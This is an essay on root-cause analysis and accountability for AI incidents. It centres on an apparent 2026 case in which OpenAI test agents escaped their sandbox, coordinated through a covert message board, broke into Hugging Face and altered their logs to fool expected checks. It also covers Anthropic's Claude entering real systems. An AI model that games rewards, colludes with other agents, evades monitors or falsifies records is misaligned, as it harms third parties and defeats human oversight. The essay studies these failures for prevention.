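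The agents' sandboxes all had access to an internal service for installing software, and the agents began using it to leave messages for one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents communicated this way and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents got onto the internet through flaws in the internal service. They then used login details that people had left exposed online, and flaws in Hugging Face's software, to take control of some of its servers and copy a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

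The attack gained the agents nothing on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving them. They had read the published ExploitGym paper, so they expected a second check on how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI had not included that check, so submitting the flags would have been enough. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to fool the check. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the check worked.

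### Why naming one agent explains little

An attribution tool would have to pick one agent and one step. The report by Wijk and colleagues and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describe several candidates, but stopping any one of them might not have prevented the break-in.

| What one agent did | Why stopping it might not have helped |
|---|---|
| Started the main message board on July 8 | Other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier |
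| Suggested looking for Hugging Face login details on July 9 | Agents in training had already found and used such details in May |
| Found working login details and posted them on July 10 | The details were public, so another agent could have found them |
| Found a way to read private files on Hugging Face's servers on July 11 | Another agent found a different way to read private data the same day |

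The definition of a decisive error does not fit this incident well. It assumes one run with one outcome, but each of these agents had its own task and its own log, and the break-in was not a failure at any of those tasks. An investigator could treat the whole episode as one enormous run and ask whether correcting a single action would have prevented the harm. With so many agents trying, it often would not. Suppose that each of 700 agents had only a 1% chance of finding usable login details, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would find them is:

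1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%

Without the agent that actually found them, the exponent is 699 and the probability is still 99.9%. The real agents shared information, so their chances were not independent, but the example shows why correcting one agent can achieve so little.

The agents were also nearly interchangeable. About 95% of them ran on the same internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, and over 90% of them quickly joined it. Because so many agents acted alike, the model and the situation explain their behavior better than the identity of any one agent does.

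Individual logs are still useful. Investigators needed them to reconstruct the order of events, and they may also help explain why a few agents behaved differently from the rest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that described the attack as "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Comparing what that agent had read with what the others had might show which messages led agents to join.

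### OpenAI's contributing factors

OpenAI names many "contributing factors", including four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to obtain a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. OpenAI partly traces these patterns to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Some agents had cheated during training and still received the reward. Over one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and shared data they were not supposed to share.

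The test also contributed to the incident. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before then. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI had also let some agents work for far longer than it allows in its products, and the agents that worked longest were more likely to find the board.

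OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it gives its customers, to measure everything the models could do. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its public products made the models less likely to break into other systems, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring of reasoning traces to these tests either. It says its present monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

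That last claim is plausible, but it concerns the system OpenAI runs now, after studying what went wrong. It also depends on staff acting on the alert. On June 27, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert about an earlier ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, a rule that may matter as much as the monitoring.

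The technical report uses the older phrase "the root cause" when discussing the models' behaviour, shortly after blaming a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Cook would recognise this as a multi-cause explanation, but none of the three causes is a decision by OpenAI, such as running the tests without monitoring. "Unexpected" is also hard to reconcile with the company's own record, because agents had built a message board in May, and another appeared about a day after the tests resumed in July.

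The report does discuss the company's decisions elsewhere. It says that one internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access around May 26, but that the leaders handling a security incident in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made the missed warnings its main finding.

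OpenAI does not explain why the warning failed to reach those leaders, or why it seemed reasonable to let the June run continue. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the report for including no reasoning from any OpenAI employee. The people who let the run continue presumably had reasons that made sense to them, and CAST investigators would have interviewed them. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to problems with its models' behaviour, so a fuller explanation may come later.

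### An outside investigation with limits agreed in advance

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, interviewed nine researchers and received about 1,300 logs. OpenAI did not pay them, but it let them use its models for free. They had agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate, mostly about what the agents did and why.

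| Possible stopping point | OpenAI's account | The outside investigation |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents did | Described, with some quoted reasoning | Examined in detail |
| Training | Examined by OpenAI alone | Outside the scope |
| The test | Impossible tasks and long running times | Impossible tasks and long running times |
| Safeguards and monitoring | Several gaps named | Outside the scope |
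| Company decisions | Missed warnings named, with little explanation | Outside the scope |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of July 7 to 13 only. The agreed period formally began on June 26, but nearly all the evidence dated from July 7 or later. The analysis therefore mostly covered events after OpenAI had received its early warnings and restarted the tests.

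A study restricted to agents will find causes in agents and their tasks, just as a tool that must return a step number will return one. The lack of findings about managers is therefore not evidence that managers played a small part. The narrow scope does not make the findings wrong, and six days would not have been enough to investigate everything.

Besides influencing the questions, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could refuse access next time. That criticism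 of the arrangement is fair, but the report also contains findings that OpenAI had little reason to welcome.

OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were more interested in how OpenAI would score them, since many had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The accounts overlap, because OpenAI accepts that concern about scoring kept many agents going, but they suggest different first fixes. Preventing theft would mean hiding the solutions better, while stopping agents from trying to beat an imaginary check might mean removing the impossible tasks or rewarding agents for reporting them.

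*If we had a misalignment warning shot* similarly argues that a bad action alone does not establish that a model meant to subvert its developer, and that the right repair may depend on whether it did. A simple filter could be enough to prevent an innocent mistake, but stopping a model that is trying to get past the filter would take stronger measures. This is a good reason to study an agent's reasoning closely, provided the investigation does not end there.

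### METR's call for root cause analysis

METR had asked for a broader kind of investigation in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have outside researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also carry out what METR calls root cause analysis, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes.

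METR uses the term for something broader than a single decisive error. It refers to causes in the plural and wants to know how both training and deployment produced them. Its interest in training resembles Reason's interest in latent conditions, because a tendency that a model acquires in May can go unnoticed until a test in July gives it an opportunity to appear. A training run also affects every agent that uses the model, so correcting the run could achieve far more than correcting one agent.

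Investigators using this approach could still stop too early. People choose the tasks in a training run, decide what earns a reward, and decide whether to continue when a model starts cheating. If investigators traced the break-in to one run and stopped there, they would be treating that run as the bad apple. OpenAI could then retrain the model without changing the procedures that let cheating earn rewards.

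METR also proposes testing such explanations by removing part of the training data, training the model again and checking whether its behaviour changes. This is a but-for test, so if either of two sets of tasks was enough to teach the model to cheat, researchers would have to remove both to see a change. OpenAI's published evidence is weaker, since it shows that the behaviour became more common during training but not which tasks produced it. OpenAI says only that reinforcing the behaviour "may have contributed".

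The August investigation included none of this work. How the behaviour arose in training was outside its scope, and Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that has just broken into another company is a sensible precaution, but it prevents investigators from rerunning the agents, which is one of their main advantages over air crash investigators. A secure laboratory would let outside researchers run such a model while keeping it contained.

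### When AI reads the logs

Wijk and colleagues found it hard to establish even what the agents had done. Many of the logs ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, and the message board contained about 1.2 million entries. The three investigators had to delegate much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The three could check only part of it.

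The analysis agents were reportedly often unreliable. They missed important findings and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so their summaries may have made the attackers' reasoning look sounder than it was. An investigator following the principle of local rationality tries to understand the people involved, but is not supposed to believe everything they say.

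GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, so it had a conflict of interest in analyzing it. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Adding a model from another company, as In and colleagues recommend for accuracy, would also have reduced the conflict of interest.

At least 96 of the logs, about 7%, showed clear signs that an agent had made the record display a different action or result from the real one. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but they could not rule out more careful falsification, which would have been harder to detect. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is difficult to reconcile with the altered logs the investigators received, unless the graders and monitors used different records.

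Most logs were also missing a little activity, and none recorded the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times by other means. Missing times would be a serious problem for a tool that must identify the earliest decisive error, because it might be unable to determine which error came first across hundreds of simultaneous logs.

Automated attribution generally relies on the log being accurate. If an agent falsified the result of an action, an attribution tool could attribute the failure to a later agent that relied on that result, or to the software that appeared to return it. Better reasoning about the same log might not correct the error. Developers would need to compare the log with records that agents cannot alter, such as those kept by the network or by the service an agent contacted.

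The reason for the falsification is also worrying. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents considered tampering because they expected an automated reader to check how they had obtained their flags. If a company used an attribution tool's verdicts to reward or penalise models in training, agents could have a similar reason to mislead the tool. Nobody has shown that this happens with current attribution tools, but it would be sensible to test for it before using their verdicts in training.

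Investigators can still use AI to read logs. Wijk and colleagues say they could not have completed the work in the available time without it. But they could question the output, request more data and revise their conclusions, and they did so over three visits. A developer who receives only an agent and step number, such as "agent 412, step 90", has much less to question.

### Three ways to explain Anthropic's incidents

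Anthropic also relied on AI to search its logs, checking about 141,000 from cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's announcement. On July 30, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The search had missed a fourth incident, from January, because it overlooked a group of logs that staff came across in August while preparing material for METR. A much wider search of about 481 million logs then found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

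Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers all four incidents. One outside partner had built the tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly, because they discounted evidence that the systems around them were real and carried on with their tasks. It found no attempt at concealment.

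Each of the main conditions could serve as the cause.

| Named cause | Who would have to act | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| The mistaken connection | The testing partner and Anthropic | A model that ignores signs of real harm |
| The false briefing | Whoever wrote the instructions | An open connection and a reckless model |
| The model's conduct | The people who train the model | An open connection for the next model |

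Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, traced all four incidents to "the same root cause", the faulty setup. There is a good argument for choosing it, because without a connection the model could not have entered real systems whatever it did, and a closed connection is easier to verify than a model's judgement. But the false briefing, the missing safeguards and the model's conduct were also common to all four incidents, so that alone does not single out the setup.

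The internet connection and the briefing were also linked. The statement that Claude had no internet access would have been true if the setup had been correct, so fixing the setup would have removed both problems. An investigator who counted them as two independent failures of defence would underestimate how likely the accident was. The refund company's case was similar, because several agents depended on one unlabelled number.

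Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a mistaken connection can't explain why it exceeded its permissions. The tests differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that correcting the faulty setup would leave an important problem unsolved.

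The false briefing makes the models' conduct harder to judge, because the instructions told Claude it was in a simulated hacking exercise, where breaking into a computer is the assigned task. Anthropic could measure how much the briefing mattered by rebuilding the situation in a properly closed environment and running it many times with accurate instructions, false instructions and different amounts of evidence that the targets were real. If the models almost always stopped when given accurate instructions, the briefing would explain much of their conduct. If they often continued, retraining would be more urgent.

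On August 31, Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two problems in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Together, these causes are a better basis for repair than the faulty setup alone. The explanation of the setup can also be taken further. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, which raises the question of which company was supposed to check the connection before each test. Leveson's hospital example involved the same kind of confusion.

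### Amazon's engineer

An explanation can also stop at a person. After outages in March 2026, Amazon pointed to an engineer who had acted on inaccurate information. This explanation may be correct, and it is milder than calling the engineer careless. But it leaves open where the information came from, why the engineer had reason to trust it, and why nothing stopped the change before it affected customers.

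The source of the information affects both who is to blame and what needs fixing. If it came from an out-of-date document, telling engineers to be careful would leave the document in place for the next reader. If an AI tool supplied it, the engineer could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the tool's mistake. The engineer might still be partly responsible for failing to check, but how much would depend on whether the company gave its engineers the time and means to check the tool's output.

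### Accepting the warning signs

Several of these explanations trace back to people who saw a warning and carried on. In her study of NASA's decisions before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalization of deviance. People notice something that should not happen, but no disaster follows, so they come to regard it as acceptable. A slightly worse occurrence then seems normal by comparison. NASA later came to accept falling foam in a similar way before the *Columbia* accident.

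OpenAI's record contains a series of possible warnings:

- On May 12, an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, staff investigating an alert found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the software service as a message board. They advised that stopping the run was not necessary.
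- On July 4, heavy activity by agents put the service out of action. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.
- On July 8, agents built new message boards.

The June decision fits Vaughan's description best. Staff saw agents communicating in a way OpenAI had not intended and let the run continue. If similar activity had caused no problems before, continuing might have seemed ordinary, much as the refunds manager dropped an approval rule after three months without a rejected payment.

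Other parts of the record fit less well. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, so they could not have come to accept its warning. That would be a failure of communication, and the remedy would be a clear route for reporting concerns. OpenAI also did not treat the July compromise as normal. Its staff took the service offline, closed the known weaknesses and reported one to the software's maker. They appear to have treated the compromise as a security flaw to repair, without recognising it as a sign of how the agents would behave when the tests resumed.

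Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends beyond one company. Anthropic says it had already described both problems it found in its models in earlier system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. METR's survey of advanced AI systems, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes and attempts to cover their tracks. According to The Decoder, METR assessed models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Publishing such problems is a sign of openness, but repeated publication can also make a problem familiar, and companies may then treat it as an expected property of their models.

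Normalization of deviance is easy to diagnose in hindsight, and companies receive many alerts that lead to nothing. To show that OpenAI or Anthropic had lowered its standards, investigators would need to compare what the company treated as a reason to stop a test at different times. They could count similar alerts over a year, including those that no accident followed, and find out how staff responded to each and why. If staff had stopped tests for minor breaches in January but allowed worse ones in June, that would be good evidence that the company had lowered its standard. If the company had never set a standard, there was none to deviate from, and it would need to write one.

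## Accountability when no single cause can be named

Suppose the mistake in the refund case had gone the other way. The company owed a customer $5,000 but sent 5,000 yen, about $33, and the customer missed a rent payment as a result. If the customer asks who was responsible and the company blames the planning agent, it has named only one of five necessary causes, and the one least able to dispute the blame. Answering that "the system failed" may be true, but it holds nobody accountable.

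### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Elish (2019) explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* that Nissenbaum listed it among four barriers to accountability, along with bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without being liable for it. One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses. So many programmers and executives had worked on it that the responsibility of key individuals was hard to see.

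Part of the problem is that people don't know who did what, which better records can fix. The rest of the problem would remain even with perfect records. In the refund case, a full history of the decisions would show that the manager, the sales department and the engineers each made a reasonable choice, and the result was still bad.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too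 much water. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

The rules for judging a system can create a crumple zone in advance. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The rules have no category for a bad handover, so only the pilot can be judged to have failed. An attribution tool that must name an agent similarly limits what can be blamed before anyone has examined the failure.

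The idea can apply even when the person is at fault. In the Uber collision in Arizona, the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own emergency braking did not operate while Uber's software was driving. There were also questions about whether the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

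Automated attribution could produce a new version of this problem. Suppose the refund company restores human approval and gives one reviewer 400 refunds a day, or 72 seconds each in an eight-hour shift. The screen shows the amount, the word "valid" from the checking agent, and a button. The reviewer approves "5000". A tool that looks for whoever missed the last good chance to catch the error would probably name the reviewer. The verdict would seem impartial because a program produced it, but the log doesn't show who set the workload or designed the screen.

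When a tool names an AI agent as the cause of a failure, blame falls on the technology rather than on people. This reverses Elish's pattern and is closer to Nissenbaum's "blaming the computer". In both cases, whoever designed the arrangement avoids blame. Nobody appears to have documented a company using an attribution tool this way, so for now the danger is a prediction.

The speed of automated attribution makes a crumple zone more plausible. Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. The Therac-25 overdoses became public only after months of inquiry, and by then blame had fallen on the manufacturer instead of the technicians. Automated attribution takes seconds or minutes, so its answer may be the first explanation anyone hears. This helps a developer who is debugging, but it is a risk when a manager is looking for someone to discipline.

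### Why "the system failed" is not enough

People who have been harmed are entitled to more than a list of contributing factors. The families of those who died on ValuJet flight 592 had good reason to ask whether anyone had behaved badly. A long list of factors can be accurate and still feel evasive, especially when it includes the organisation that wrote it.

Some conduct is also plainly culpable. If the refunds manager had learned that payments were going out in the wrong currency and told the staff not to look into it, the missing currency field would still have been a cause of the next loss, but it would not excuse the manager. An arsonist is guilty even though the fire also needed oxygen and dry timber. Finding several causes therefore doesn't settle whether anyone is culpable.

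Penalties also matter for prevention. If every loss leads only to a finding that the system failed, a company may decide that occasional losses cost less than a better system. Dekker's warning that punishment silences people applies mainly to individuals who hold information, so it is a weaker argument against fining a company, although a company can also withhold information.

### Separating learning from blame

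Aviation deals with the conflict between preventing accidents and assigning blame by giving the two jobs to different bodies. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention contains the accident investigation standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. It makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Courts and regulators can still assign blame or liability in separate proceedings.

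The separation depends on protecting evidence. Annex 13 restricts the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements unless a designated authority decides the benefits outweigh the damage to future investigations. In the United States, federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of civil suits for damages, but the parties can still collect the underlying facts themselves.

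This partly answers Dekker's claim that punishing and learning are mutually exclusive. The two conflict when one interview serves both purposes, because a mechanic who may go to prison has reason to say little. They conflict less if the investigator cannot pass on what the mechanic says. But this protection is never complete, because the mechanic knows that a prosecutor may investigate anyway and that the report is public even where a court will not admit it as evidence.

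AI developers mostly investigate their own incidents, so they lack this separation. They have to write one report for engineers who need to learn from it, customers who want reassurance, and lawyers who may use it against the company. The engineer who could best explain why nobody acted on a warning may be the person whose explanation would damage the company most. An independent investigator with protected interviews would help, as long as a regulator could still demand the logs.

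### Just culture and who draws the line

Some organisations try to combine learning and accountability under a just culture, a set of rules that protects honest reporting but not every kind of conduct. In a common version, the organisation consoles people who make slips, coaches those who drift into risky habits, and disciplines those who knowingly take an unjustifiable risk. European Union aviation law protects staff whose actions were in keeping with their experience and training, but not gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

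The dispute is about who decides which unsafe acts deserve punishment. James Reason thought that a small share of them did, and that a workforce would not respect a system that tolerated those acts. Sidney Dekker replies that people draw the line between acceptable and punishable acts rather than finding it in the acts themselves. A shortcut that everybody takes can look like normal work to a colleague and like recklessness to a prosecutor who knows that someone died. Dekker therefore asks who draws the line and what they stand to gain.

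One established aid is the substitution test, which involves asking whether someone else with similar training would have done the same in the same situation. The refund company could run this test by giving ten other reviewers a batch of 400 requests in which one amount has no currency. If eight approved that request, disciplining the first reviewer would be arbitrary. If none did, the company would have reason to look more closely at how that reviewer worked.

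A serious weakness of the test is that it excuses bad practice that has become common. If every manager in an industry drops the same safeguard, each can defend the decision by pointing to the others. The test works better for judging people who have to accept the conditions of their job than for judging those who set them.

No one is ideally placed to decide whether conduct was blameworthy. The reviewer's manager knows the work but may have set the workload. A court is independent, but knowing the outcome may bias its judgment. A panel of colleagues and outsiders reduces both problems if the company chooses it before an accident and excludes anyone who controlled the reviewer's working conditions. The panel could judge reviewers and engineers, but it would have trouble judging the directors who appointed it, so their conduct is a matter for regulators and courts.

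### Grading responsibility

Neither approach settles how much responsibility each contributor bears. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to calculate it. Someone whose act was not a cause scores 0. For everyone else:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this party's own act became decisive.

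Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. Changing one vote would not change the outcome. If five other voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6 to 5, and that one vote would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each of the 11 voters scores 1/6. If the candidate had instead won by 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes would already have been decisive, so k would be 0 and each of those six voters would score 1.

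| Case | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of 1,001 to 0 | 500 | 1/501 for each voter |
| Vote of 11 to 0 | 5 | 1/6 for each voter |
| Vote of 6 to 5 | 0 | 1 for each voter in the majority |
| Original refund loss | 0 | 1 for each of the four steps |
| Refund with a wrong account and a missing currency | 1 | 1/2 for each of those two mistakes |

The scores add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 vote and to 6 in the 6–5 vote, so they are not shares of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that the measure does not behave like a probability, so a court could not use it directly to divide damages.

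The measure cannot be used to single out a culprit either, because any but-for cause scores 1. All four steps of the original refund loss score 1, as does the decision to drop the approval rule.

This measure does correct the mistaken assumption that five contributors must each bear a fifth of the responsibility. Each necessary contributor scores 1, however many others there are. Redundant contributors score lower. If ten agents had each posted a working password and any one of them was enough for a break-in, each agent would score 1/10. A wrongdoer could therefore lower their score by recruiting accomplices, which makes the score hard to accept as a measure of guilt.

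Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, because it depends on what someone knew before acting. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed:

degree of blame = sum of (probability of each situation × degree of responsibility in it)

In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and kill him, but only one rifle holds a live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. None of them knows who has the bullet, so if each thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to hold it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

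This is more useful for judging the refunds manager. Suppose the manager thought there was a 1% chance that dropping the rule would let through a bad payment that a reviewer would have stopped. The manager's degree of blame is 0.01 × 1, or 0.01. Now suppose that a few questions would have revealed the shop in Japan and the limits of the checking agent, and that someone who knew about them would have put the chance at 60%. Judged by what the manager should have known, the degree of blame is 0.6. Which figure to use depends on whether the manager had a duty to ask those questions, which the formula can't determine.

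Chockler and Halpern note that blame usually rises if it is calculated from what a person believes after the harm rather than before it, and that different legal theories have considered each of these states of knowledge relevant. An investigator who means to judge what the manager knew before the loss, but uses what everyone learned afterwards, will usually assign too much blame.

Chockler and Halpern's measure deliberately leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had. Someone who deliberately caused a loss and someone who accepted the same risk to prevent a worse one could receive equal scores. The scores also depend on how the analyst describes the event, and a lawyer could dispute that description as easily as the word "cause". In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first. Her degree of responsibility is 1/2 or 1, depending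 on how the model represents the throws and which alternatives it allows.

### What the reporting laws ask about causes

Recent laws require some AI developers to report serious incidents but require little information about why they happened. California's SB 53 is now in force, and according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's reporting system must cover the date of a "critical safety incident", the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The list does not include the incident's cause. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and amending a report later is optional.

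New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required each report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualified and a short, plain description. Amendments have since replaced New York's definition of an incident with California's (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

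The European Union asks for more. Sidhu and colleagues report that, under the European Commission's template, developers first describe what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave definitive root causes to the final report. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for a root cause analysis, which it defines as covering the model's outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including failed safeguards. A developer could therefore list several causes, despite the name.

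| Rule or proposal | What it asks about causes |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No separate question |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 version | No separate question |
| European Commission template | Likely cause first, root causes in the final report |
| OECD framework | Whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, with more detailed categories |
| Template by Sidhu and colleagues | Any number of suspected contributing factors |

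None of these forms requires a developer to name exactly one root cause. The American laws instead require too little detail, since a developer could describe an incident as "agents misused an internal service" and say nothing about monitoring or management. Fifteen days is too short for a good causal analysis, and an early guess can become the official explanation. A brief first report is therefore sensible, but California's law does not require a fuller one later.

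The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose would suit the refund case better. It lets a reporter select several factors, including "organisational context" and "governance or policy gaps", and mark some other facts as known, estimated or unknown. The company could record the dropped approval rule without claiming it was the only cause. Sidhu and colleagues also want monitoring records to include changes to safeguards and oversight, which would include the decision to drop the rule.

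SB 53 covers only grave events, including harm from a catastrophic risk and deaths or injuries after a loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. No injuries were reported in the Hugging Face break-in, so the deception clause would probably be the most likely route for reporting a similar incident.

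Cal OES's page for the state's reporting portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, invites confidential reports from developers and the public. The law exempts developers' incident reports from public records requests. But its section on incident reporting does not prohibit using a report in a lawsuit, and it lets the Attorney General share reports with other parts of government. The protection is therefore much narrower than aviation's. From 2027 the state must publish anonymised annual summaries, but other developers will learn little about causes from them if the reports do not include any.

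### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It does not base its case on the conduct of one agent or employee. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

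California alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair competition, which under state law includes unlawful and misleading business practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants restitution, court orders to stop the practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. In its complaint, the state also says that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

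The state avoids both kinds of crumple zone by placing the fault in safeguards and monitoring, but it still looks for one underlying cause. The complaint calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. A culture, like a careless pilot, can be a root cause if people stop asking questions once they have blamed it. Blaming the culture would not explain, for example, why the warning from May never reached the leaders who needed it.

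The word "foreseeable" also needs care, because whoever uses it already knows what happened. In this case the state can point to evidence from before the attack, including the earlier message boards and the June alert. A fair judgment depends on what a competent developer would have expected from those signs at the time.

Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents, alleging deception and recklessness* (2026) reports OpenAI's response. A spokesperson said the company had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The spokesperson also said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. This argument resembles the substitution test and has the same weakness. If other labs would have done the same, OpenAI is not a bad apple, but its safeguards could still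 have been inadequate.

The suit also shows how learning from incidents conflicts with assigning blame when the same institution does both. The Attorney General says the state needs detailed information so that people can analyse and prevent such incidents, but is also seeking penalties from the company that holds it. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material and redacted messages. If that is accurate, it is serious, because a regulator needs facts to protect the public. But a company facing a lawsuit might be expected to behave this way, which is a reason to give a separate investigator the power to compel evidence solely for prevention.

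### The duty to prevent harm

Much of the difficulty comes from treating accountability as a matter of who caused the harm. A company can also be accountable for failing to take precautions it had a duty to take. SB 53 partly works this way, requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false statements about doing so. A regulator can check compliance without identifying which step went wrong, and even if nothing did.

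The refund company's failure to compare payments with orders could be a breach of duty even if it did not contribute to the loss, because a company that moves other people's money should know whether it is paying the right amounts.

A victim who wants compensation usually has to show that a breach caused the loss, but the law seldom requires a single cause. Under California's standard jury instructions, the defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm but need not be the only one. Many legal systems also let a victim recover the whole of an indivisible loss from one of several wrongdoers, who can then dispute their shares among themselves. The customer who was owed $5,000 and received 5,000 yen has an even simpler claim, because the company still owes nearly all of the money, whichever agent made the mistake.

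A company can also keep "the system failed" from becoming an excuse by assigning duties in advance. One person might be responsible for the approval rules, another for the message format, and a third for checking that payments match orders. After a loss, investigators can ask whether each person did what the job required.

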